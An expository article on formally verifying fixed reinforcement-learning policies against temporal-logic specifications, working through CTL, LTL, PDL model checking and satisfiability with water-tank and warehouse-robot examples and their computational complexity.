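# Checking a fixed AI policy against a temporal specification: how hard it is

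## What is checked, and what counts as tractable

Model checking is a way of deciding by computer whether a system obeys an exactly stated rule about its behaviour over time, for example that two trains never occupy the same stretch of track. Baier and Katoen (2008), in *Principles of Model Checking*, trace it to work in the early 1980s by Clarke and Emerson and, independently, by Queille and Sifakis. Engineers have since applied it to communication protocols, hardware and spacecraft software. Unlike testing, which examines only some of the situations a system can get into, model checking covers all of them. However, it needs an exact description of the system, and the work can grow very fast as the system gets larger.

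This method has been applied to trained AI policies more recently. In reinforcement learning, a program improves its way of acting by trial and reward, and the result is usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into actions. Once training stops, the network is an ordinary mathematical function, so anyone who has its weights can compute what it does in a single situation. It is much harder to find out what it does in every situation over long stretches of time. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that tests alone cannot settle this, partly because failures may appear only under rare conditions and partly because a policy's own actions determine which situations it meets next.

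### The closed loop as a transition system

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes and remembers to its next action. The environment is everything that responds to those actions. Together they form a closed loop in which the policy outputs an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the policy observes that state and outputs another action.

Suppose a water tank has four levels: 0 (empty), 1 (low), 2 (full) and 3 (overflowing). At each step, a controller either runs a pump, which adds one unit of water, or leaves it off, while the tank's users draw either one unit or none. When the pump runs at level 1, the tank ends the step at level 2 if nobody draws water and at level 1 if somebody does. The tank starts at level 1, and training has produced a policy that runs the pump at levels 0 and 1 and leaves it off at levels 2 and 3.

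The standard mathematical form for such a loop is a transition system. Baier and Katoen define it as having six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a relation that lists the states each action can lead to from each state, a set of initial states, a set of basic facts, and a labelling that gives the facts true in each state. For the tank, the states are the four levels, the actions are "pump" and "off", and useful facts are `low` (true at levels 0 and 1), `full` (level 2) and `overflow` (level 3). A run is a sequence of states that starts in an initial state and follows the relation. A state is reachable if some run contains it.

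Without a fixed policy, level 2 has steps to three levels. Leaving the pump off leads to level 1 or 2, and pumping leads to level 2 or 3. Fixing the policy deletes every step whose action differs from the policy's output. This removes the pumping steps at level 2, which were the only way to overflow, and the "off" steps at level 1, which were the only way to run dry. In the closed loop that remains, only levels 1 and 2 are reachable, and each has steps to itself and to the other.

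The users' choices remain open, so each reachable level still has two possible successors, and nothing in the transition system determines which one comes next. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. Baier and Katoen stress that the model supports no statement about how likely a given step is. They use nondeterminism, among other things, to represent an unpredictable environment, such as the customer of a vending machine. Tripakis (2019), in *Transition systems*, gives the practical reason for using it, which is that it lets a modeller leave things out. Here, the model can omit why people draw water. The verdict "no overflow" then covers every pattern of water use, plausible or not, but a verdict of "unsafe" may rest on a pattern that would never occur.

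How much choice remains after the policy is fixed depends on the loop. *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (2022) treats neural controllers that steer a linear system, and writes the closed loop as `x_{t+1} = f(x_t)`. No choice remains there, because each starting point produces exactly one run, and the difficulty comes from the continuum of possible starting points. If a policy picks its actions at random, freezing its weights still leaves a choice of action, because every action with positive probability remains a possible step in the system. Memory can also increase the number of states. If the tank's policy also remembered the previous three levels, a state would have to record both the current level and the memory, and four states would become as many as 4 × 4³ = 256.

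Model checking examines a model of the system, so its results apply to the real system only as far as the model is accurate. If the real pump sometimes adds two units, the proof about the modeled tank doesn't apply to the real one.

### Three languages for rules about time

A temporal specification is a formula about how the basic facts change along a run. Three families of formulas matter here, and the tank example is enough to show how they differ.

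Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977, describes single runs of a system. `X p` means that p holds at the next state, `F p` that p holds now or at some later state, and `G p` that p holds now and at every later state. `p U q` means that q holds at some point and p holds at every state before it. Formulas can be combined with "not", "and" and "or". A system satisfies an LTL formula if every one of its runs does. The tank satisfies `G ¬overflow`, which means that it never overflows. It does not satisfy `G F full`, which means that it is full again and again, forever, because the level always stays at 1 if somebody draws a unit at every step.

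Computation tree logic (CTL), introduced by Clarke and Emerson in 1981, describes states and the futures that branch from them. Every temporal operator has a prefix, `A` for "on all futures" or `E` for "on at least one future". `AG ¬overflow` again means that the tank never overflows. `AG EF full` means that it is always possible to fill the tank later. This is true of the tank because, from level 1, a single step in which nobody draws water fills it. No LTL formula expresses this property, because LTL describes individual runs, and a run doesn't include what could have happened instead. Conversely, CTL has no equivalent of the LTL formula `F G p`, which means that from some point on p holds permanently.

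Propositional dynamic logic (PDL) puts programs inside formulas. Fischer and Ladner (1979), in *Propositional Dynamic Logic of Regular Programs*, introduced it for reasoning about the correctness of software. Its programs start from basic actions and grow by four constructions:

- `α ; β` means "do α, then β";
- `α ∪ β` means "do α or β";
- `α*` means "repeat α any finite number of times";
- `A?` means "go on only if A is true".

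The formula `[α]A` then means that A holds after every execution of α that finishes, and `⟨α⟩A` means that A holds after at least one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Propositional Dynamic Logic* defines each program as a set of pairs (x, y) such that running the program from state x can end in state y. `[α]A` is true at x exactly when A is true at every y that α pairs with x.

PDL can express the policy in the formula, leaving the environment alone as the system. Before the tank's policy is fixed, both actions are available everywhere. The formula `[(pump ∪ off)*] ¬overflow` is then false at level 1, because pumping twice while nobody draws water floods the tank. The trained policy, "if low then pump, else off", can be written in PDL as the program `π = (low? ; pump) ∪ (¬low? ; off)`, and the formula `[π*] ¬overflow` is true at level 1. This works for a rule with a handful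 of cases, though hardly for a neural network.

In PDL, `[α]A` concerns only executions that finish, so a program that never finishes satisfies it trivially. Streett extended PDL in 1982 to express that a program can loop forever, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Plain PDL suits rules about what may or must hold after some actions, while LTL and CTL suit rules about what must eventually happen.

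### "Never" and "eventually"

Rules of the form "a bad thing never happens" are safety properties. Formally, in Baier and Katoen's definition, a property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, that no continuation can turn into a run satisfying the property. The absence of overflow is a safety property, and so is their cash machine example, "no money comes out before a correct PIN goes in". The cash machine rule can't be checked by looking at single states in isolation, because it depends on the order of events. A property that only requires every reachable state to meet some condition, such as not overflowing, is called an invariant, and checking it means checking whether any reachable state breaks the condition.

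Liveness properties have the form "a good thing eventually happens". No finite beginning of a run can refute them, since the good thing may still happen. A counterexample must be an infinite run, and in a system with finitely many states it can always be a path into a loop. For example, the loop from level 1 back to level 1 is a counterexample to "the tank is eventually full".

That counterexample may seem unfair, since nobody draws water at every step forever. The usual remedy is to add an assumption about the environment to the formula. If the states also record whether anyone drew water in the last step, we can write `(G F pause) → (G F full)`, which means that if people pause infinitely often, the tank is full infinitely often. The tank satisfies this. Another remedy is to set a deadline. "Full within ten steps" is a safety property, because ten steps without a full tank are enough to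 violate it. A deadline replaces an unbounded horizon, which covers all future time, with a fixed number of steps.

### One decision or a whole run

Much of what researchers call verification of neural policies concerns neither kind of temporal property. Marzari and colleagues separate step-wise from multi-step verification. A step-wise check takes a network f, a region X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs, and determines whether f(x) is in Y for some x in X. It does not involve the environment. In their example, a robot with a distance sensor scores three actions, forward, left and right, and an obstacle stands directly ahead. X contains all readings within a small error of the true one, and a violation is any reading in X for which "forward" gets the highest score.

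A multi-step check tests whether any run of the closed loop from a given set of starting states ever enters an unsafe state. It needs a model of how the environment responds, which can be written as a transition system, with the safety requirement expressed in temporal logic.

A policy that passes one kind of check can fail the other. A robot that never drives forward into an obstacle ahead can still turn left into one beside it, and Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at every step while small errors add up to a failure over a long run. A policy can also fail a step-wise check but be safe when it runs. If the tank's policy left the pump off at level 0, it would fail the step-wise rule "pump when empty", but the fault would be harmless for a tank that starts at level 1, because that tank never gets to level 0. The policy would fail the check anyway because a step-wise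 check covers every input in its region, including inputs that the loop never produces.

All but three of the methods in the survey's table work on single steps, and according to the survey, multi-step verification has no standardised benchmarks. A neural policy announced as verified may therefore have been verified only for single steps.

### Two problems and their cost

Model checking takes one system and one formula. It decides whether that system satisfies that formula.

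Satisfiability takes a formula alone. It decides whether at least one system exists that satisfies it.

The tank satisfies `AG ¬overflow`, so the answer to the model-checking question is yes. The answer to the satisfiability question for `(AG ¬full) ∧ (EF full)` is no, because no system can both rule out a full tank and allow one. The two problems differ greatly in how much computation they require. Complexity theory counts the steps an algorithm takes on the worst input of length n and describes how that number grows with n.

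A problem is conventionally called tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input size n. For n = 100, on a machine that does a billion steps per second, an algorithm that needs n² steps finishes in ten microseconds, while an exponential one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 40 trillion years. The convention is rough, since an algorithm that needs n⁵⁰ steps is polynomial but would also take too long to be useful.

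P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof may take much longer. The classic example is deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes it true. A correct assignment is easy to check, but there are 2ⁿ possible assignments for n variables. coNP is the class where every "no" has such a proof. For the robot with the obstacle, asking whether some sensor reading makes it drive forward has the form of an NP problem, because one such reading proves the "yes", and that same reading proves the "no" when we ask whether the robot is safe for all readings, which gives that question the form of a coNP problem.

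PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Such an algorithm may run for exponentially many steps, because it can reuse the same memory. EXPTIME contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, where the number of steps is at most 2 raised to some polynomial in n. Undecidable problems are harder than all of these, since no algorithm gives the correct answer on every input, however long it runs. The best-known example is deciding whether an arbitrary program ever halts.

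A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, meaning that a polynomial-time translation turns each input of the other problem into an input of this one with the same answer. It is complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. Complete problems are the most difficult problems in their class, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would make every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time. Hardness describes the worst inputs of a given length. Step-wise verification of neural networks is NP-hard, as Marzari and colleagues note, but solvers handle many networks quickly.

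P is contained in NP, NP in PSPACE, and PSPACE in EXPTIME, and coNP also lies between P and PSPACE. The time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965, shows that P and EXPTIME differ, but no other two of these classes are known to differ. At least one class in the chain from P to EXPTIME must therefore be strictly smaller than the next, but nobody has shown which. As of early December 2026, it was still unknown whether NP equals P, coNP or PSPACE, though most researchers assume that it equals none of them.

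Proving that a policy-checking problem is NP-hard or PSPACE-hard rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only under a widely shared assumption. A proof of EXPTIME-hardness rules one out unconditionally, and a proof of undecidability unconditionally rules out any algorithm. The difference in difficulty between the two PDL problems is also unconditional, because Fischer and Ladner proved that a formula can be checked against a given structure in time polynomial in the size of both, while satisfiability needs time that grows almost exponentially with the size of the formula.

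### The length of the input

All of these statements express the computing resources required as a function of n, the length of the input. That length depends on how someone writes the system down, and whether checking a policy is tractable depends mostly on this choice.

Suppose a plant has 30 valves, each open or closed, and a policy that at every step closes the lowest-numbered open valve. An explicit description of this system lists every step and all 2³⁰ states, a little over a billion. A compact description is a program of a few lines. Baier and Katoen give an algorithm that checks an invariant by searching through the reachable states. Its running time is of the order of N(1 + |Φ|) + M, where N is the number of reachable states, M the number of steps between them and |Φ| the length of the condition. This is about as fast as an algorithm can be relative to the length of the list, but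 it is exponential in the length of the program, because each extra valve adds a few symbols to the program and doubles the number of states.

Checking a policy takes the same total time whether the input lists its states or describes them with a program. Listing the states moves some of the work into preparing the input, which the complexity bound doesn't count. In practice, hardly anyone starts from a list. Baier and Katoen remark that model checkers usually take program-like descriptions of systems and generate each state's successors as needed. They also count the explosion in the number of states among the method's main weaknesses.

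A compact description shows structure that an algorithm can exploit. The successes that Baier and Katoen record include a train model made of 1,421 small state machines, which together have 10⁴⁷⁶ states, too many for any computer to visit one at a time. An exponential worst case is therefore a reason to expect difficulty, but it doesn't prove that a particular system is infeasible to check.

Neural networks are extremely compact descriptions. A small policy for balancing a pole on a cart might take four numbers as input, pass them through 64 hidden units and score two actions. Its 450 weights, at 32 bits each, take up 14,400 bits. Its four inputs, also 32 bits each, have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The polynomial-time result for listed systems still holds for this policy, but it is useless because the list would be too long to write. If the inputs are treated as real numbers,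 no finite list exists, and Baier and Katoen warn that model checking is in general not computable for systems with infinitely many states.

The specification is also part of the input. For CTL and PDL, checking a listed system takes time polynomial in the length of the formula. For LTL, the standard algorithms take time linear in the number of states but exponential in the length of the formula, which people accept because their formulas tend to be short. Deadlines can cause similar growth. "No crash within 1,000,000 steps" adds seven digits to the specification, but a checker that works through the steps one at a time has a million of them to do, and each further digit multiplies that number by ten.

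## A robot with six listed states: model checking CTL and PDL

A delivery robot in a warehouse picks up a parcel at its dock, drives to a lane that forklifts also use, waits until the lane is clear, crosses it, hands over the parcel and returns to the dock. With one more state for a collision, the closed loop has six states and seven steps:

- dock → loaded
- loaded → wait
- wait → wait (action `hold`)
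- wait → cross (action `go`)
- cross → delivered (action `move`)
- delivered → dock
- crash → crash

Each state has one basic fact of the same name. Training has fixed the policy, which outputs `hold` while a forklift is near and `go` once the lane is clear. Two steps still lead out of `wait` because the model omits the forklifts, so it doesn't determine how long the lane stays busy. The environment also allows a step from `wait` to `crash`, for a robot that drives out in front of a forklift, but this policy never does that, so the closed loop doesn't include the step. The state `crash` stays on the list anyway. It has a step to itself because CTL describes infinite runs, so every state needs a successor.

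Two rules seem natural for such a robot. It should never crash, written `AG ¬crash` in CTL, and whenever it has loaded a parcel, it should eventually deliver it, or `AG (loaded → AF delivered)`. The robot obeys the crash rule but breaks the delivery rule.

### Labelling the states

Clarke, Emerson and Sistla (1986), in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, gave an algorithm for finding which states of a finite system satisfy a CTL formula. Until then, people had mostly proved such properties by hand from axioms and inference rules, which was tedious and took ingenuity. The algorithm splits the formula into subformulas and works from the shortest to the longest, labelling each state with the subformulas that are true there. When it reaches a longer subformula, the states are already labelled with its parts, so it handles only one operator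 at a time.

The crash rule is the easier one. `AG ¬crash` is short for `¬E[true U crash]`, which means that no future leads to a crash. To find where `E[true U crash]` holds, the algorithm starts with the one state where `crash` holds and searches backwards. Since `true` holds everywhere, it adds every state that has a step into the set collected so far. The only step into `crash` comes from `crash` itself, so the search stops with just that state. The algorithm then labels the other five states with the negation. One of them is `dock`, where the robot starts, so the robot never crashes.

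If a flaw in the policy added an eighth step, from `cross` to `crash`, the same search would collect `cross`, `wait`, `loaded`, `dock` and finally `delivered`, and the rule would fail at all six states.

The delivery rule is harder to check. `AF delivered` is short for `A[true U delivered]`, and it requires delivery on every future, so finding one path that leads to delivery isn't enough. Clarke and colleagues use a depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before backing up to try another. The search marks each state when it arrives. If `delivered` is true there, it labels the state `AF delivered`. Otherwise it checks the state's successors and labels the state only if all of them have the label. If the search reaches a state that is marked but not labelled, it returns "false", because either it has already found that the state fails, or it is still exploring that state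 and has followed a cycle back to it without a delivery.

From `dock`, the search goes to `loaded` and then to `wait`. One successor of `wait` is `wait` itself, which has a mark but no label, so `AF delivered` is false at `wait` and therefore also at `loaded` and `dock`. The state `cross` gets the label because its only successor is `delivered`. The state `crash` leads only to itself, so it doesn't get the label.

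The implication `loaded → AF delivered` is now false at just one state, `loaded`. The outer `AG` rules out every state from which the robot can get there:

| State | `AF delivered` | `loaded → AF delivered` | `AG (loaded → AF delivered)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| dock | false | true | false |
| loaded | false | false | false |
| wait | false | true | false |
| cross | true | true | false |
| delivered | true | true | false |
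| crash | false | true | true |

The delivery rule holds only at `crash`, where it is trivially true because a crashed robot never loads another parcel. Replacing `AF` with `EF` gives `AG (loaded → EF delivered)`, which means that whenever the robot is loaded, some path leads to delivery. This is true at `dock`, since the robot can go from `loaded` through `wait` and `cross` to `delivered`.

### The robot that waits forever

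When a formula fails, Clarke and colleagues' program tries to find a path that demonstrates the failure. For the delivery rule, the counterexample is this run:

dock, loaded, wait, wait, wait, …

Like the water tank's counterexample, this is a path into a loop, and anyone can check it against the list of steps without trusting the program that found it. Some failures can't be shown by a single path. The flawed robot with the eighth step violates the rule `AG EF dock`, which means that the robot can always get back to its dock. A run into `crash` shows where the rule fails, but showing that the dock is out of reach from there requires the whole set of states reachable from `crash`.

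Whether the waiting run is a fault in the robot depends on the forklifts. If the lane always clears eventually, the run will never happen. In LTL we could write this assumption into the formula, as with the water tank, but CTL cannot express it. Clarke and colleagues therefore redefined `A` and `E` to range only over fair paths. The user picks one or more sets of states, and a path is fair if it visits each set infinitely often.

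For the robot, we can pick the set of all states except `wait`. To find fair paths that never reach a delivery, the algorithm deletes `delivered` from the graph and looks for cycles that contain a state from the chosen set. The loop at `wait` contains no such state, and the loop at `crash` contains one but can't be reached from `dock`. So every fair path from `dock` includes a delivery after each loading, and the delivery rule holds.

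Clarke and colleagues had the same problem with a real design, the alternating bit protocol, which sends messages over a channel that may lose or garble them. They checked three formulas on a model with 251 states. Together, the formulas required that every message arrive before the sender issues the next one. All three were false because the channel might destroy the same message each time the sender repeats it. When they added a fairness condition that excluded such runs, all three were true.

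For a trained policy, such an assumption can hide a defect. The model has only one state for waiting, so it doesn't record whether the lane is busy or clear. An overcautious policy that waits forever at an empty lane would produce the run that the fairness condition excludes. A better model splits `wait` into a busy state and a clear one, and assumes only that the robot doesn't stay in the busy state forever. If the policy waits forever in the clear state, the run is fair and the checker reports it.

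### A PDL program on the state graph

The PDL formula `[hold* ; go ; move] delivered` means that after any number of holds, then a go, then a move, the parcel is delivered. It is true at `wait`, the state where the robot can get stuck.

*Model Checking Propositional Dynamic Logic with All Extras* (Lange, 2005) evaluates such formulas with matrices of zeros and ones. Each program gets a matrix with one row and one column per state, and a 1 in row x and column y means that the program can lead from x to y. The matrix for `hold` has a single 1, from `wait` to `wait`. `hold*` also allows zero repetitions, which lead from every state to itself, so its matrix has six 1s, all on the diagonal. The matrix for `go` has a 1 from `wait` to `cross`, and the one for `move` has a 1 from `cross` to `delivered`. Multiplying the matrices for `hold*`, `go` and `move` in that order, with "and" in place of multiplication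 and "or" in place of addition, gives a matrix with a single 1, from `wait` to `delivered`. When the program starts at `wait`, it can therefore end only in `delivered`, and the parcel is delivered there.

The formula is also true at the other five states, but only because the program can't run from them. Checking `⟨hold* ; go ; move⟩ delivered` as well helps catch these cases, because it requires at least one execution that ends with `delivered` true. This second formula is true only at `wait`.

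The PDL formula holds even though the delivery rule fails in CTL. A run in which the robot holds forever refutes CTL's `AF`, but it cannot refute the PDL formula because it never completes the program. An extension of PDL adds `repeat(α)`, which is true at any state where α can be repeated forever. Lange's algorithm evaluates it by finding the states from which repeating α leads into a cycle. For `repeat(hold)`, the only such state is `wait`.

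Matrices get unwieldy for larger systems, since a million states make a matrix with 10¹² entries. The checker can instead turn the program into a finite automaton, a small machine that reads actions one at a time. The automaton for `hold* ; go ; move` needs three states. It stays in q₀ on `hold`, moves to q₁ on `go`, and moves to q₂ on `move`, which completes the program. The checker then searches through pairs of a robot state and an automaton state, taking a step only when the robot and the automaton can both take the same action. From (wait, q₀), it reaches (cross, q₁) and then (delivered, q₂), so it visits three of the 18 possible pairs. The formula holds because the search reaches no pair with q₂ in which `delivered` is false.

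*Extended Computation Tree Logic* (Axelsson, Hague and colleagues, 2010) treats PDL as a variant of CTL's `EF` in which an automaton restricts the sequences of actions that count. A formula `⟨α⟩A` requires some path through the system and some run of the automaton that accepts the path's actions, so a checker can choose both together, step by step. `[α]A` is equivalent to `¬⟨α⟩¬A`, so the same search handles it. The joint search does not work for stronger operators that combine "some path" with "all runs of the automaton". For these, a checker must first convert the automaton into a deterministic one, which has only one run per sequence of actions and can be exponentially larger.

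### The running time

In a single pass, the labelling algorithm enters each state at most once and follows each step at most once. The time for a pass is therefore proportional to the number of states plus the number of steps, which is 6 + 7 = 13 for the robot. The algorithm makes one pass for each subformula, and a formula has as many subformulas as it has operators and operands, counting repetitions. In basic operators, the delivery rule is

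`¬E[true U (loaded ∧ ¬A[true U delivered])]`

The delivery rule has length 9, and the robot has 6 states and 7 steps, so the check takes on the order of 9 × (6 + 7) = 117 elementary operations. Clarke and colleagues proved that the time is in general at most proportional to |f| × (|S| + |R|), where |f| is the length of the formula, |S| the number of states and |R| the number of steps. For a system with a million states and ten steps from each, checking the delivery rule would take about 99 million operations, which a current computer can do in about a second. In the 1980s, Clarke and colleagues checked systems with several hundred states in seconds and thought the method suitable for up to a few thousand. Fairness multiplies the time bound by the number of sets that fair paths have to visit.

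PDL has the same kind of bound. The automaton for a program has about as many states as the program has symbols, so the number of pairs to search is at most proportional to the size of the system times the length of the program. Lange (2002), in *Games for Modal and Temporal Logics*, also achieves linear running time, but uses a game in which one player tries to prove the formula and the other tries to refute it.

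Checking remains polynomial even for much richer programs. Lange's matrix algorithm also handles programs that run backwards, the intersection and complement of programs, and programs defined by context-free grammars, which can require, for example, as many unloadings as loadings. The bound rises to the order of |f|² × |S|⁵, which is far too slow for a million states. Some of the same additions make satisfiability far harder or even undecidable.

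### Why parallel computers may not help

CTL model checking is P-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems in P, because every other problem in P can be translated into it. The translations must be much weaker than polynomial-time ones, since a polynomial-time translation could solve any problem in P without the model checker. *Model Checking CTL Is Almost Always Inherently Sequential* (Beyersdorff, Meier and colleagues, 2011) uses translations that constant-depth circuits can compute.

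A game gives a short proof that the problem is this hard. Two players take turns moving a pebble along the edges of a graph, and the first player wins if it lands on a node t. Deciding whether the first player can force a win is P-complete. As Lange shows for PDL with only one action, a model checker can decide it too, and in CTL the formula is

`t ∨ EX (t ∨ AX (t ∨ EX (t ∨ AX …)))`

`EX` stands for a move the first player can choose, and `AX` stands for every possible reply. The formula needs enough nested operators to cover the longest game that matters, so it gets longer as the graph grows.

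Most researchers doubt that any P-complete problem is in NC, the class of problems that a parallel computer can solve in polylogarithmic time with a polynomial number of processors. Polylogarithmic time means a fixed power of the logarithm of the input size. For an input of a million symbols, the square of the logarithm is only about 400. If a single P-complete problem were in NC, every problem in P would be too.

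Beyersdorff and colleagues looked for parts of CTL that are easier to check. With unrestricted negation, even one temporal operator makes model checking P-complete. If negation may not apply to temporal operators, checking is in NC for formulas that use only `EX` and `EF`, or only `AX` and `AG`. The crash rule `AG ¬crash` is such a formula, but the delivery rule, which contains `AF`, is not. They conclude that parallel computing can't be expected to speed up CTL model checking significantly when formula length matters as well as system size.

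That seems a little too pessimistic for checking policies. P-completeness makes polylogarithmic time unlikely, but a hundred processors could still finish a job fifty times sooner than one. Also, the hard cases need formulas whose nesting grows with the system. The delivery rule has the same nine symbols whether the robot has six states or six billion, and each pass is a search for paths or cycles in a graph, which is in NC. So parallel hardware can help a lot, at least in principle, when a short rule applies to a large list of states.

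### LTL and CTL*

CTL* drops CTL's requirement that every temporal operator have its own prefix. It allows any LTL formula after an `A` or `E`, so it contains both logics. It can express the fair version of the delivery rule directly:

`A ((G F ¬wait) → G (loaded → F delivered))`

This is true at `dock`, and the checker needs no special definition of fair paths. However, Clarke and colleagues proved that model checking for CTL* is PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTL.

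Labels on states are no longer enough. Suppose a robot passes n forks in a row, turning left or right at each, and each corridor leads past some of m shelves. The formula `E (F s₁ ∧ F s₂ ∧ … ∧ F sₘ)` means that some route passes all the shelves. The shelves still missing at a fork depend on the route so far, which a label on the fork can't record. Checking whether such a route exists is NP-hard, because the forks can stand for the variables of a logical formula, the turns for true and false, and the shelves for the conditions that an assignment has to meet. CTL avoids this difficulty by not allowing several `F`s under one `E`. The obvious way to express the same requirement in CTL is to list every order in which the robot might pass the shelves, and ten shelves have 3,628,800 possible orders.

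The standard method for LTL uses automata that read infinite runs. *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification* (1986) set out the idea it builds on, that every temporal formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the runs satisfying it. The checker negates the rule, builds the automaton for the negation, and combines it with the system. If the automaton accepts any infinite run of the system, the system can break the rule.

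For the robot, the negated delivery rule is `F (loaded ∧ G ¬delivered)`, which means that the robot loads a parcel at some point and never delivers anything afterward. A two-state automaton is enough to recognize such runs. It starts in p₀ and may move to p₁ when it reads `loaded`. In p₁ it can continue only while `delivered` is false, and it accepts a run if it stays in p₁ forever. Combining the six robot states with the two automaton states gives 12 pairs. The search finds a loop at (wait, p₁), which gives the same counterexample as the CTL algorithm.

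The running time is exponential because of the size of the automaton. Each of its states records which subformulas the rest of the run still has to satisfy, and k subformulas allow up to 2ᵏ such records, which is about a thousand for ten subformulas and a trillion for forty. The total time is proportional to the size of the system times the size of the automaton. The problem stays in PSPACE because the checker can generate the automaton's states as it needs them and keep only a few in memory. Checking CTL* takes little more time. The algorithm takes an innermost subformula that starts with `A` or `E`, uses the LTL method to find the states where it is true, and replaces it with a new basic fact. It repeats this until no `A` or `E` remains.

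Clarke and colleagues saw the PSPACE result as a reason to restrict themselves to CTL. That reason is weaker when the system is large and the rule is short. With a million listed states, the two-state automaton for the delivery rule produces at most two million pairs, which is manageable. LTL checking takes a lot of computation when the rule itself is long, for instance because it lists forty errands the robot has to complete or forty assumptions about its surroundings.

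## Asking whether any system could meet the specification

The delivery robot breaks the rule that it must deliver every parcel it loads, but a better robot might keep it. Some sets of rules are beyond any robot. Suppose three people at the warehouse each write one:

- `AG (loaded → AF delivered)`: whenever the robot is loaded, delivery always follows.
- `AG (loaded → EG ¬delivered)`: whenever the robot is loaded, it may hold back forever, in case the lane stays busy.
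- `EF loaded`: the robot can get loaded.

Here `EG p` means that p always holds on at least one future. The last two rules together imply `EF (loaded ∧ EG ¬delivered)`, which means that some run reaches a loaded state from which delivery may never happen. This is the negation of the delivery rule, so no system satisfies all three rules. Any two of them are compatible. A robot that never loads anything satisfies the two `AG` rules, a robot whose lane always clears satisfies the delivery rule and `EF loaded`, and the six-state robot satisfies everything except the delivery rule.

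Model checking is a poor way to discover a conflict between rules because it shows only that each design checked breaks some rule. Showing that every possible design will break one requires a satisfiability test, which takes only the formula as input.

### Why small systems are enough

An algorithm can't try every system, because there are infinitely many and some have infinitely many states. For PDL, Fischer and Ladner proved that it only needs to consider systems with at most 2ⁿ states, where n is the size of the formula, because if any system satisfies the formula, then so does one of these. This result is called the small-model property, since logicians call a system that satisfies a formula a model of it.

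The proof starts with a system of any size that satisfies the formula and merges all states that agree on every part of the formula. There are about n parts, each either true or false, so at most 2ⁿ merged states remain. Fischer and Ladner showed that merging doesn't change the truth value of any part.

An algorithm could therefore guess a system of that size and check it in polynomial time with a model checker. Real computers can't guess in this way, and trying every candidate would take too long. For a formula of size 10, the candidates have up to 1,024 states, and there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ ways to choose the steps between 1,024 states.

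*Decision Procedures and Expressiveness in the Temporal Logic of Branching Time* (Emerson and Halpern, 1985) shows with a counterexample that merging fails for CTL. A robot has a state sᵢ for every number i, in which it waits i more times and then delivers. `AF delivered` is true in every state, because every countdown ends. But merging leaves finitely many states, so two different waiting states must become one. This creates a loop in which the merged robot can wait forever.

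Emerson and Halpern repaired the proof. For each state where `AF delivered` should hold, the merged system still contains a loop-free piece in which every path ends in a delivery. Joining copies of these pieces end to end gives a genuine model with at most n × 8ⁿ states. This bound is larger than the one for PDL but still only exponential in n. For n = 10, it is about 11 billion states.

Some formulas do need that many states. The textbook chapter *Computability and Complexity* describes a binary counter in PDL. The formula uses k basic facts as binary digits, and requires them all to be zero at the start and the number they form to grow by one at each step. Every model must pass through all 2ᵏ numbers, although the formula's length grows only with k². With 30 digits, the formula is a few thousand symbols long, and any system that satisfies it needs over a billion states.

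### Deleting what cannot be met

A better algorithm builds one large system from the formula and then deletes the parts that can't work. Pratt's *A Near-optimal Method for Reasoning About Action* (1978) gave an exponential-time method for PDL, and Emerson and Halpern adapted this approach to CTL.

The formula `AF d ∧ ¬EF d`, where d stands for `delivered`, is small enough to work through by hand. It means that delivery is certain but will never happen. Both temporal operators can be unfolded by one step, with `AX` for "at every next state" and `EX` for "at some next state":

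- `AF d` is equivalent to `d ∨ AX AF d`.
- `EF d` is equivalent to `d ∨ EX EF d`.

This gives a list of six formulas: `d`, `AX AF d`, `EX EF d`, `AF d`, `EF d` and the whole formula. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to mark them true or false. Most are inconsistent, for example those in which `d` is true and `AF d` false. The truth values of `d`, `AX AF d` and `EX EF d` determine the rest, so eight consistent sets remain:

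| Set | `d` | `AX AF d` | `EX EF d` | `AF d` | `EF d` | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | true | true | stays |
| 2 | true | true | false | true | true | goes in round 2 |
| 3 | true | false | true | true | true | stays |
| 4 | true | false | false | true | true | stays |
| 5 | false | true | true | true | true | stays |
| 6 | false | true | false | true | false | goes in round 1 |
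| 7 | false | false | true | false | true | stays |
| 8 | false | false | false | false | false | stays |

Only set 6 makes the whole formula true.

The algorithm now treats the sets as states and draws every step their contents permit. If `AX AF d` is true in a set, `AF d` must be true in all its successors. If `EX EF d` is false in a set, `EF d` must be false in all its successors. Both conditions apply to set 6, and only set 6 itself meets them.

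The next step is to delete every set that has no successor or lacks a particular kind of successor it requires. Set 7, for instance, needs a successor where `EF d` is true and one where `AF d` is false, and it has both.

The algorithm also deletes a set if it contains `AF d` or `EF d` and the delivery never comes. For `EF d`, it looks for a path from the set to one where `d` is true. For `AF d`, it marks the sets where `d` is already true and works backwards. It marks another set containing `AF d` if that set has at least one marked successor and its marked successors can meet all its requirements for particular successors. When it can add no more marks, it deletes the unmarked sets that contain `AF d`.

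Set 6 fails this test. Each step is allowed on its own, because `AF d` is true again in the next state, but the next state is always set 6, so the delivery never happens. Removing set 6 leaves set 2 with no successor, so set 2 is removed in the next round. The other six sets stay, but none of them makes the whole formula true, so no system satisfies it. `AF d` alone is satisfiable, since four of the surviving sets contain it.

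For a formula of length n, the list has at most n entries if a formula and its negation count as one, so there are at most 2ⁿ consistent sets. That is about a thousand for n = 10, a million for n = 20 and 10³⁰ for n = 100. Every round before the last deletes at least one set, and the work per round is polynomial in the number of sets, so the total is at most 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant c.

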